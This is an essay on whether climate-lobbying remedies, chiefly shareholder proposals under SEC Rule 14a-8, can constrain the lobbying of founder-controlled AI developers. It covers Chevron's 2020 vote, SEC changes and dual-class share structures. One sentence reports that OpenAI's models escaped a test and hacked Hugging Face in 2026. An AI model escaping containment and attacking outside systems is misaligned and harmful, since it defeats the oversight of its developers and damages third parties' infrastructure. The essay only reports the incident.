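# Why climate lobbying remedies may not transfer to privately held and founder-controlled AI developers

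## Climate lobbying remedies and the argument against transferring them

Lobbying is legal and ordinary, but in climate policy it often contradicted what companies had promised. Companies pledged to cut their emissions to net zero, meaning that they would emit no more greenhouse gas than they removed, and then they or their trade associations lobbied against laws that would have reduced emissions. Over more than a decade, investors and campaigners developed ways to make them stop. Critics of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now see a similar gap between what those companies say about the dangers of AI and what they do in legislatures. The climate methods may not work on AI companies, however, because they differ from the oil companies, carmakers and banks on which the methods were used.

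InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, assessed 293 large companies and judged that nearly 60 per cent of those with net-zero or similar targets were at risk of "net zero greenwash" because of how they lobbied, as Euronews (2023) reported. ExxonMobil, the mining company Glencore and the carmaker Stellantis were among the companies whose lobbying conflicted with their pledges.

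In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) estimate that US-listed companies active on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 a year lobbying for it from 2001 to 2025. Most of the spending against it came from oil and gas companies (about $262 million over the whole period) and utilities (about $251 million), and utilities also spent the most in favour. These sums are small compared with what was at stake. Leippold and colleagues cite an estimate by Meng and Rode (2019) that lobbying cut the chance of passing the Waxman-Markey bill, a failed 2009 plan to cap US emissions and let companies trade permits, by 13 percentage points. Meng and Rode put the social cost of that reduced chance at $60 billion.

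### The six remedies

A lobbying remedy here means any method outsiders or owners use to try to bring a company's lobbying into line with its stated views or with the public interest. Climate campaigners have relied on six of these remedies.

Investors' main tool is the shareholder proposal, a usually advisory resolution that a shareholder places on the ballot of a company's annual meeting. In a typical climate lobbying proposal, investors request a report on how the company's lobbying, including lobbying it funds through trade associations, fits its climate targets. Trellis, in *Investors and activists demand an end to funding for lobby groups*, counted at least 54 proposals on climate lobbying or political spending filed from the start of 2024. The 30 lobbying proposals voted on by the time of publication averaged 26.7 per cent support.

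In public scoring, an outside group grades each company's lobbying and publishes the grade. According to Trellis, InfluenceMap reviews company websites, investor calls, disclosures and responses to government consultations, then labels a company "misaligned", "aligned" or something in between. Investors use the results. InfluenceMap reports in *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* that its assessments of more than 150 companies feed into the benchmark of Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate.

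A company reviewing its trade association memberships compares the positions of the associations it funds with its own, publishes the result and, in principle, leaves those that work against it. Unilever left the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business organisation and a long-standing opponent of climate legislation. Microsoft audited its associations, admitted it did not always agree with the Chamber on climate, and said it hoped for better alignment.

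Disclosure laws put lobbying on the public record. In the United States, companies must report every quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying and on which issues, but not which side they took. State rules are less complete, and Leippold and colleagues found meaningful data for only 19 states.

Deception lawsuits target companies whose conduct doesn't match their public statements. Several US states and cities have sued oil companies for allegedly misleading the public about climate change. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, has warned that lobbying that contradicts a company's public position can also mislead investors and so create legal trouble.

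Employees and customers can also apply pressure by speaking up, leaving or buying elsewhere. ClimateVoice, an advocacy group founded by a former sustainability executive at Google and Facebook, collected 975 signatures from sustainability professionals who pledged to push their employers to lobby for climate policy and quit associations that obstruct it.

### What a remedy needs in order to work

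All six remedies depend on the same four conditions and fail if any one is missing. Someone has to see the lobbying, judge it by a standard, hold some power over the company, and use that power to make the lobbying hurt the company more than it helps.

It is hard for outsiders to see how companies lobby on climate. Leippold and colleagues examined 288,596 federal lobbying reports and found that about a tenth concerned climate. Most of these did not reveal the most important fact, which is whether the company was for or against climate action. The researchers had to infer this from the campaign donations of each company's executives and hired lobbyists, counting reports linked to mainly Republican donors as probably anti-climate and those linked to mainly Democratic donors as probably pro-climate. The method held up when they checked it against InfluenceMap's grades. Lobbying through trade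 associations is even harder to trace, because outsiders have to guess how much of a member's fee was spent on each issue.

Climate campaigners can also judge a company's policy positions against an agreed benchmark, the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments set a shared limit for warming. It also matters who does the judging. Truist, a US bank, reviewed its own trade associations and concluded that most were at least partly aligned with its climate goals, but 41.2 per cent of the shares voted at its 2024 meeting backed a proposal for a report on its lobbying.

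Each remedy relies on a different kind of power. Shareholders can vote, courts can award damages, and engineers can resign. InfluenceMap has no power of its own, and its grades have an effect only when investors or journalists use them.

Campaigners most easily underrate the last requirement. A company that spends a few hundred thousand dollars a year on lobbying would save very little by stopping, and it would lose its chance of defeating a law that might cost it billions. A remedy has to outweigh that loss. There is some evidence that markets penalize lobbying against climate policy. Leippold and colleagues found that since 2010, companies with one standard deviation more anti-climate lobbying have had annual returns about 3 percentage points higher, which they interpret as the premium investors demand for holding a stock exposed to future climate law. They also found that share prices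 fell when companies disclosed such lobbying. If they are right about the premium, opposing climate policy makes capital more expensive, but a company that expects to lose more from a carbon price will keep paying it.

The record of these remedies is mixed even in climate lobbying. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar told Trellis that shareholder support above 30 per cent generally counts as a strong prompt for management to act, and the average lobbying proposal fell short of that. The trend has been better in Europe, where the share of companies that InfluenceMap rated misaligned fell from 34 to 14 per cent, according to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*. But European companies were also adapting to stricter climate law, so it is hard to know how much any remedy contributed.

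### The frontier developers and the charge against them

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Meta, and xAI (owned by SpaceX).

Oil companies spent years playing down the harm their products did, whereas AI executives have publicly warned about the dangers of theirs. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet by early 2026 Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says the companies helped to bring this about, and accuses them of releasing powerful systems while they "fight tooth and nail against meaningful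 regulation, and then cry for help". Some critics go further and treat the warnings as part of the lobbying. AlgorithmWatch, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI does now.

The evidence for the charge comes mostly from particular bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risk. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic ended up neutral, and the governor vetoed it. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied to OpenAI that the bill only required large labs to do what they had already promised, as PYMNTS reported in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Anthropic supported a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025, and OpenAI opposed it, according to *AI companies policy advocacy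 Sep 2025* (2025), a company-by-company record on the forum LessWrong. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. According to the LessWrong record, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobbied against part of the EU's AI Act while avoiding public opposition to it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The record's author is a harsh critic of the companies, and the claim that they are even more hostile to regulation in private is only an impression, but their positions on the state bills are easier to check.

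Most of the more recent reports concern OpenAI. In April 2026 it backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, found that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races while opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity.

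Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, about 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2020. Campaigners like to cite this figure, but it proves less than it seems to because it includes anyone who worked on AI even once, for any client and on any side.

For a long time, Anthropic did not fit this charge well. It supported SB 53, opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws, and gave at least $40 million to a political committee that also opposes them. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026).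 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop legally than it is now. After the backlash, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

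The developers reply that they can oppose one bill without opposing regulation. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency able to block a model's release; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, voluntary at first; and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

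The reply's logic is plainly right. Bills can be bad, and a company that wants one national rule has a reason to dislike fifty state ones. But a preference for federal law matters only to the extent that Congress is likely to pass one. Wiener said in 2024 that he doubted it would, and it has not done so in the two years since, so preferring a federal rule has so far meant no rule in practice.

In August 2026, after its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane concedes that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the state bills it now backs, and attributes the change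 to the recent jump in capabilities. He also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which is true of its position in 2026 but omits its opposition in 2025.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Lehane's version would cover only the few well-resourced frontier labs, which would answer much of that objection. Amodei's plan, published on 30 November, is much tougher than the October draft. It includes mandatory audits, evaluators inside the labs, and government authority to block training as well as releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026),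 in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, group it with similar appeals from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and note that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first such essay.

The charge is well supported for OpenAI, Google and Meta between 2024 and 2025, but more open to dispute now. A lobbying remedy would address whether the developers' lobbyists will work for the rules their chief executives request.

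### The argument against transfer

The case that climate remedies will not carry over to these companies rests on four supposed differences.

1. Climate investors could vote. Frontier AI developers have no public shareholders, or else have a controlling holder, a person or group able to decide most shareholder votes alone. Shareholder proposals are therefore either impossible or futile.
2. Many companies under climate pressure could change their lobbying and keep their business. The risk from a frontier model comes from the same capability that the developer sells, so a strict safety law would hit its main source of income. No outsider can impose a cost greater than the lobbying is worth.
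3. Climate change is under way, and governments have agreed on a limit. The worst harm from AI is prospective: people predict it, but it has not yet occurred on the scale they fear. Outsiders therefore lack a standard for judging the lobbying, and courts lack an injury to compensate.
4. Climate policy divided thousands of companies across many industries, and some of them stood to gain from it. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI. They can easily lobby as a bloc, and staff or customers who object have few other places to go.
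5. Therefore the climate remedies will not bring frontier AI developers' lobbying into line.

Each of the first four premises threatens some remedies but not others, so one false premise does not by itself defeat the whole argument. A company without public shareholders still has to file lobbying reports, and it can still be sued or lose its engineers. It can also be scored. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) was already comparing developers' positions on AI safety bills side by side in July 2025. The conclusion follows only if the premises together rule out all six remedies.

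They also mix two claims. The first is that a remedy cannot be used, because there is no ballot to put a proposal on or no injury to sue over. Company charters, securities law and court rulings can settle that. The second is that people can use the remedy but the company will carry on as before. This is a prediction about behaviour, and it should be compared with what the remedy achieved on climate. If a lobbying proposal at an AI developer won a quarter of the vote and management ignored it, that would not be evidence that AI is different, because climate investors have already had roughly the same disappointment.

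The first premise is now out of date. It was largely true until mid-2026, at least for developers other than Alphabet and Meta, which have had public shareholders for years. SpaceX then listed in June and Anthropic on 19 November, while OpenAI, at last report, had filed only confidentially. Outsiders can now buy shares in most of the companies that build frontier models. Whether they can get a question about lobbying onto the ballot depends on federal securities rules, state law and each company's charter.

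## The right to put lobbying to a shareholder vote

Few shareholders of a large company attend its annual meeting. Before the meeting, the company sends all shareholders a proxy statement describing the matters up for a vote and a card for telling a company official how to vote their shares. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), this proxy process had replaced the meeting as the main forum for shareholder voting by the early twentieth century. A proposal that isn't on the company's card therefore reaches almost no shareholders.

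Shareholders can get their proposals onto the proxy card through Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Since 1942, the SEC has required public companies to print qualifying proposals in their own proxy statements, at little or no cost to the shareholder. In September 2026, it proposed abolishing the rule for every company, including oil producers and AI developers.

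### From filing to ballot

An investor needs only $2,000 in shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one, to file a proposal. The proposal can then go to a shareholder vote, as one on climate lobbying did at Chevron, the US oil company, in 2020.

It began with a letter. Two hundred institutional investors managing $6.5 trillion asked Chevron how it was handling its climate lobbying, and the filers judged its reply unresponsive. ICCR's *Climate Lobbying Report* names BNP Paribas as the lead filer of the proposal that followed. (ICCR, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, is a coalition of investors.)

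The filers asked Chevron's board to report within a year on whether its lobbying, both direct and through trade associations, was consistent with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The report was also to cover the risks created by any misaligned lobbying and what Chevron planned to do about them, if anything. The filers did not ask Chevron to stop lobbying or to leave an association. Chevron printed their reasoning in its 2020 proxy statement, under the heading *Stockholder proposal regarding report on climate lobbying*. They reasoned partly as diversified owners, investors such as pension or index funds that hold shares across the whole economy and so bear costs that one company imposes on others. The filers argued that delays to climate policy would make the economy less stable and their portfolios more volatile. They would bear that cost even if the delays benefited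 Chevron.

A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot can rely on any of thirteen grounds. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues describe the process in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, written on behalf of investor groups that want to keep it. The company can argue, for instance, that the proposal deals with ordinary business operations, that it has already done most of what the filer wants, or that state law does not treat the subject as one for shareholders. It must give the SEC its reasons, and it bears the burden of proof. Until November 2025, companies normally asked SEC staff for a no-action letter saying the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, since only a court can decide whether an exclusion is valid. But when the staff disagreed with a company, the company usually printed the proposal. Chevron did so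 in 2021 after the staff rejected both of its grounds for excluding a climate proposal (IR Impact, *Chevron faces two climate change shareholder proposals*, 2021).

The two sides can also settle, with the company agreeing to publish something and the filer withdrawing the proposal before a vote. Averages of recorded votes therefore leave out cases where the threat of a vote was enough, which may make the remedy look weaker than it is.

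If there is no settlement, the board prints its reply beside the proposal. Chevron's directors recommended a vote against, arguing that the company already disclosed plenty about its lobbying, that opponents of the oil industry were well funded, and that Chevron could not build coalitions if it only joined groups that already agreed with it. They also said that letting one constituency decide how Chevron took part in policymaking would mean failing in their duty to shareholders. An AI developer could make all of these arguments almost unchanged.

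On 27 May 2020, shareholders cast 618.3 million votes for the proposal and 538.3 million against, a majority of 53.5 per cent, according to Chevron's *Form 8-K* (2020). Chevron excludes abstentions from this calculation. If it had counted the 97.5 million abstentions as votes against, support would have been 49.3 per cent.

Another proposal on the same ballot requested a report on Chevron's lobbying in general, and it won only 28.6 per cent of the vote. The two requests overlapped heavily, so the link to climate probably explains much of the gap. But Chevron's *Form 8-K* (2021) records that a general lobbying proposal won 47.9 per cent a year later. This suggests that investors could be dissatisfied with Chevron's lobbying even when a proposal did not mention the Paris goal.

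### What Chevron did with the result

The proposal was advisory, so the majority vote did not oblige Chevron's board to act. Director elections have more force, because under the rules in Chevron's *2021 proxy statement* (2021), a director who receives more votes against than for must offer to resign, although the board then decides how to respond. An advisory vote therefore puts pressure on a board mainly if investors are willing to vote against directors who disregard it.

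Chevron responded in part to this vote. In December 2020, it published a climate lobbying report (Chevron, 2020) describing the climate work of the US associations to which it paid more than $100,000 a year. The report concluded that they "help advance chevron's view on the energy transition". Chevron kept its memberships, arguing that leaving would reduce its influence over what the associations did. It also took some credit for changing them. For example, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers had historically opposed carbon pricing but now judged such plans case by case.

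Mulvey (2021), a campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called Chevron's report greenwashing in *Chevron Fails Shareholders with its Climate Lobbying Report*, objecting that the positions of both Chevron and its associations fell far short of what the Paris goal required. BP and Shell had gone further than Chevron by leaving some trade groups, and Total had just quit the American Petroleum Institute.

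Mulvey is right that Chevron avoided the question. Shareholders had asked how its lobbying compared with the Paris goal, and Chevron mostly described how its associations' positions compared with its own climate principles. It acknowledged that its table covered only selected work, and it named no association whose lobbying conflicted with Paris. Still, Chevron had published a report on the subject within a year, and a proposal like this can demand little more than that, since the company writes the disclosure itself.

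In 2021 Follow This, a Dutch activist group, made a stronger proposal, asking Chevron to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel (Scope 3 emissions), and 60.7 per cent of the votes supported it. Chevron began reporting the carbon intensity of its products but refused to set Scope 3 targets because they would clash with its plan to produce more oil and gas. The asset manager AXA IM considered this response unsatisfactory and voted in 2022 against re-electing the chair and members of the sustainability committee, according to its *Climate change*.

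The lobbying vote led to the same kind of escalation, but slowly. At the 2021 meeting, the first after the lobbying vote, every Chevron director won at least 76 per cent support. In 2023 the investor Wespath urged shareholders to vote against two directors, Wanda Austin and Enrique Hernandez, because the company had still not given a "meaningful response" to the 2020 majority. In a statement reproduced in *Director votes*, by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), Wespath said that investors had repeatedly engaged with Chevron without observable progress.

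### Support after 2020

Climate lobbying proposals won an average of 26.7 per cent of the vote in early 2024, half of what the proposal at Chevron had won. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets an average against one unusually successful campaign. The individual results, which come from Chevron's filings and from Trellis, vary a good deal.

| Company | Year | Subject of the report that filers wanted | Votes in favour |
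|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron | 2020 | Climate lobbying | 53.5% |
| Chevron | 2020 | Lobbying in general | 28.6% |
| Chevron | 2021 | Lobbying in general | 47.9% |
| Truist | 2024 | Lobbying in general | 41.2% |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 2024 | Lobbying in general | 38.4% |
| NextEra Energy | 2024 | Climate lobbying | 32.5% |
| PACCAR | 2024 | Climate lobbying | 29.3% |
| Wells Fargo | 2024 | Lobbying and net-zero goals | 28% |

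By 2024, some of the plainer requests were winning more support than those that mentioned climate. The requests were made at different companies with different shareholders, so the pattern may mean little. But it is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to file at an AI developer, where there is no equivalent of the Paris goal. A filer could ask only what the company lobbies for and through whom.

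Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reports that the number of climate and environmental proposals peaked in 2024 and that support for them had begun to fall earlier. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, whose funds hold large stakes in most big US companies, have reduced their support. In May 2026 the Canadian group Investors for Paris Compliance announced that it was closing. It had set out to test whether investors could enforce companies' net-zero promises, and it concluded that the approach "only works at the margins".

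Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* found that the number of environmental and social proposals on US ballots also dropped significantly in 2025, partly because of new SEC staff guidance on what companies could exclude.

### Proposals at the technology companies

Proposals about AI have fared better. Hong, who works for the proxy adviser ISS (which advises investors on how to vote), found that their number did not fall in 2025. Average support for them did fall, but excluding the few environmental AI proposals, it fell less than support for environmental and social proposals as a whole.

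Most of these proposals concerned how AI affects people, covering child safety, misinformation, the use of personal data, job losses, and sales of AI for surveillance or use in conflict zones. Others sought closer board oversight of AI. Hong's list of subjects does not include lobbying on AI law. The climate lobbying proposal has therefore been little tested in AI, and low votes on these other subjects are only indirect evidence of how it would do.

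The nearest equivalent so far is a set of proposals about electricity use, which the non-profit As You Sow and several investors filed for the 2026 meetings of Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. They asked how each company would keep its climate commitments given the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres. Like the Chevron filers, they were holding a company to its own promises. All three companies recommended voting against the proposals, arguing, as Chevron had, that they already disclosed enough.

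Amazon said the proposal put to its shareholders got less support than a similar one in 2025. At Meta and Alphabet, shares with extra votes give founders and executives tight control, so the proposals were always unlikely to win a majority. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the percentage mattered less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors. The law professor Jill Fisch similarly said that alerting other shareholders to a risk might affect the share price.

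That may be so, but it is a modest aim, and a proposal can only signal concern if the company has to print it.

### The SEC withdraws as referee

In October 2025 SEC Chairman Paul Atkins suggested a way for companies to exclude advisory shareholder proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that a company could ask its lawyers for an opinion that such proposals were improper under the law of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. He had "high confidence" that SEC staff would then let the company leave them out. Lobbying proposals are almost always advisory, so this would have let any Delaware company, including Chevron, keep nearly all of them off its ballot.

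The following month, the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on exclusions for the 2026 season. The one exception, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process for 2026 Proxy Season* (2025), was for companies that argued a proposal was improper under state law, the ground Atkins had just recommended. On any other ground, a company could still get a letter stating that the staff did not object, but the staff would base it on the company's own assurance, without examining the merits.

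Atkins told a conference in mid-2026 that the change "did not create the chaos that many feared", according to Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Filers had brought only six lawsuits over exclusions. The law firm Freshfields found that 66 per cent of known proposals had reached company ballots by mid-June 2026, up from 59 per cent a year earlier (Ballotpedia, *SEC moves to eliminate shareholder proposal rule, shift power to states*, 2026).

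Lewis and colleagues interpret the same season differently. They say many companies printed proposals they could have excluded because they did not want to risk a lawsuit, and those that did exclude proposals targeted small shareholders who could not afford to sue. Proposals on AI were at a disadvantage because the staff had never issued guidance on them. Companies also obtained no-objection letters against proposals on political spending, which the staff had consistently refused to let them exclude.

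Lewis and colleagues are campaigning for the old system, but their account is compatible with the Freshfields figure, because the overall share of proposals that reached a ballot could rise while some kinds did worse. A proposal about lobbying on AI law might be one of those kinds, since it would combine a new subject with a political one. Lewis and colleagues also warn that one season under a temporary policy is weak evidence of how companies would behave if they knew the old system was gone for good.

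The right to put lobbying to a shareholder vote may now be gone for good. On 14 August 2026, SEC staff stopped responding to companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, including requests based on state law, and stopped issuing no-objection letters (Debevoise, *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process*, 2026). A company must still notify the SEC when it leaves out a proposal, but it makes the decision itself, and a shareholder who disagrees has to go to court.

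### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC formally proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and took public comments until 20 November. As of 1 December it had not taken a final vote but could do so before the 2027 season, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points against the plan.

Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether it had to include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. A shareholder might still be able to raise an omitted proposal at the meeting, or mail proxy cards to other shareholders at their own expense. But the SEC would also make it easier for management to vote against such a proposal with the shares of people who had expressed no view on it. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of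 Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the company would briefly describe the proposal, state how it intended to vote, and add a box to its proxy card that shareholders could tick to withhold their votes. Anyone who returned the card without ticking the box would give management that vote. One box could cover all the omitted proposals.

The same day, the SEC also proposed to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, the public filings in which large shareholders make their case to other shareholders without collecting votes themselves. Investors can use these notices to escalate a dispute with a company, as Wespath did against Chevron's directors in 2023.

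The SEC's (2026) main reason is that it never had the authority to make the rule. In 1934 Congress allowed it to regulate how companies solicit proxies, in the public interest or to protect investors. In 1942 the SEC reasoned that if management knew a shareholder was going to raise a proposal at the meeting, a proxy statement that left it out would mislead the other shareholders. That reasoning depends on state law letting shareholders raise such proposals. Atkins doubts that state law lets them raise advisory ones, and the SEC now argues that the rule intrudes on matters that belong to the states. ICCR's Tim Smith calls the legal arguments "questionable". ICCR and As You Sow had already sued the SEC in March 2026 over the staff's original withdrawal, arguing that it had skipped the required rulemaking procedure.

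The SEC also has practical objections. It estimates that rescission would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Atkins complains of a "tyranny of the minority". One individual was responsible for about 41 per cent of the proposals that came to a vote in the 2026 season, and only 8 per cent of that person's proposals won a majority. This is a fair complaint about how easy it is to file, but a weaker argument for abolishing the rule, since the SEC could make filing harder instead, and the rule already lets companies exclude proposals that won very little support in earlier years.

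McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule, and cites research that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3 per cent abnormal rise in the share price. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, credits proposals with spreading annual elections of directors, which about 40 per cent of S&P 500 companies held in 1999 and 88 per cent in 2025. These benefits are good reasons to keep the rule, but they come from proposals about how companies run themselves and are not evidence that a vote can change a company's lobbying.

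The plan has opponents beyond climate investors. Ceres quotes Peter Flaherty, head of the conservative National Legal and Policy Center, and Carlos Curbelo, a former Republican congressman, who both want shareholders to keep the mechanism.

Much would depend on what the states did next. The SEC says the federal rule may have discouraged them from writing their own laws on shareholder proposals, so there may be little to replace it. Texas already lets companies require investors to hold as much as $1 million in shares to file a proposal, 500 times the federal minimum, according to Ballotpedia. A pension fund could easily meet that requirement, but most individuals and many of the religious and charitable investors who file proposals could not. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports fears of a "race to the bottom", in which states compete for companies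 by making proposals harder to file. Where state law leaves the matter to a company's bylaws, the board can often change those bylaws without asking shareholders.

### A weakness that AI developers share

There is little sign that a shareholder vote on Chevron's lobbying changed what the company lobbied for. This casts doubt on the argument against transfer, which assumes that climate investors had an effective vote that investors in AI developers lack. Chevron was about as favourable a test as possible, because it had no controlling holder, its shareholders could judge it against an international agreement, and a majority of votes went against the board. Chevron then published a report that found nothing wrong and stayed in its trade associations. The vote still had some value, since it gave critics a document to attack and gave some investors a reason to oppose directors.

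Since then the remedy has weakened for all companies, for reasons unrelated to AI. Support has fallen, large fund managers have lost interest, and filers can no longer turn to SEC staff when a company excludes their proposals. Founder control is a serious additional obstacle at some developers, but removing it would give their shareholders at best the position that Chevron's had in 2020, and perhaps a weaker one.

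The newly listed developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, may hold their first annual meetings as public companies after the SEC has abolished the rule. Even if the rule survives, an investor who first bought Anthropic shares when they listed will not have held them long enough to file a proposal until November 2027.

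## Shareholders without control

An investor's lobbying proposal on Anthropic's ballot will fail if the company's founders agree to oppose it. At SpaceX or Meta, one man can defeat such a proposal. All three companies have public shareholders, so "privately held" no longer explains why outsiders can't make them change.

The description "privately held and founder-controlled" combines three facts about a company, and each can be true without the others. The company may be unlisted, meaning that its shares don't trade on a stock exchange. An unlisted company publishes little about itself, and its investors normally have no federal right to put a proposal on a ballot. A few people may own nearly all of the company, which leaves no pension or index funds to file a proposal. Or insiders may be able to outvote everyone else, however many shares they have sold. A fund can then file a proposal, persuade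 every other outside investor and still lose.

Anthropic's outside investors lost formal power when the company listed in November 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company worked in its last weeks as a private one. Holders of its voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one of its seven directors. Shareholders now elect three of the seven in a general vote, but the founders hold most of the votes. The outside investors had consented to something like this. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' control before it listed.

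One seat in seven was never worth very much, and outsiders got information in return, because Anthropic had to explain its voting arrangements in a public prospectus. Outsiders know less about OpenAI. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), tax law scholar Ellen Aprill says it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

### Who controls each developer

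| Developer | Listed | Who can decide most shareholder votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No; had filed confidentially as of June 2026 | No public ballot; the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Its seven founders, acting together |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Since June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Alphabet | Yes | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg |
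| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody |
| Amazon | Yes | Nobody |

OpenAI is the only one of these companies still unlisted, but it has many outside owners. Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, holds 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The owners of the other 74 per cent therefore cannot appoint any. If OpenAI listed under the same arrangement, its new shareholders might be able to vote on some matters, but they would have no say over the board.

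Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling holder, and each share carries one vote, so their shareholders can outvote management, as Chevron's could. The claim that AI developers lack such shareholders is false for these two companies, and campaigners who want to try the climate method under conditions close to the original should probably start there. They can't use Amazon's votes to influence Anthropic, however, because Amazon's 14.6 per cent stake in it (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*) carries no vote on general matters.

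Developers outside the United States vary just as much in ownership and control, but American shareholder proposals are of no use at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of its directors, and as a foreign company it is exempt from the US rules on proxy voting. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, was unlisted in 2025 and belonged mainly to its founder. Mistral, a French developer, was also unlisted, though it had sold large stakes to private investors.

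Founder control isn't unique to AI either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41 per cent of all companies that listed. Over the previous 45 years the proportion was about 10 per cent. Climate campaigners mostly dealt with older companies that had listed when multiple share classes were less common. They would face the same obstacle at many recently listed companies, including those outside AI.

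### How Anthropic's shares work

Anthropic separates the claim on profits from the vote that a share normally carries with it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares, describes how.

The public bought Class A shares, which each have one vote and a normal claim on profits. Together, the Class A shares carry 49.9 per cent of the vote on general matters, however many Anthropic issues.

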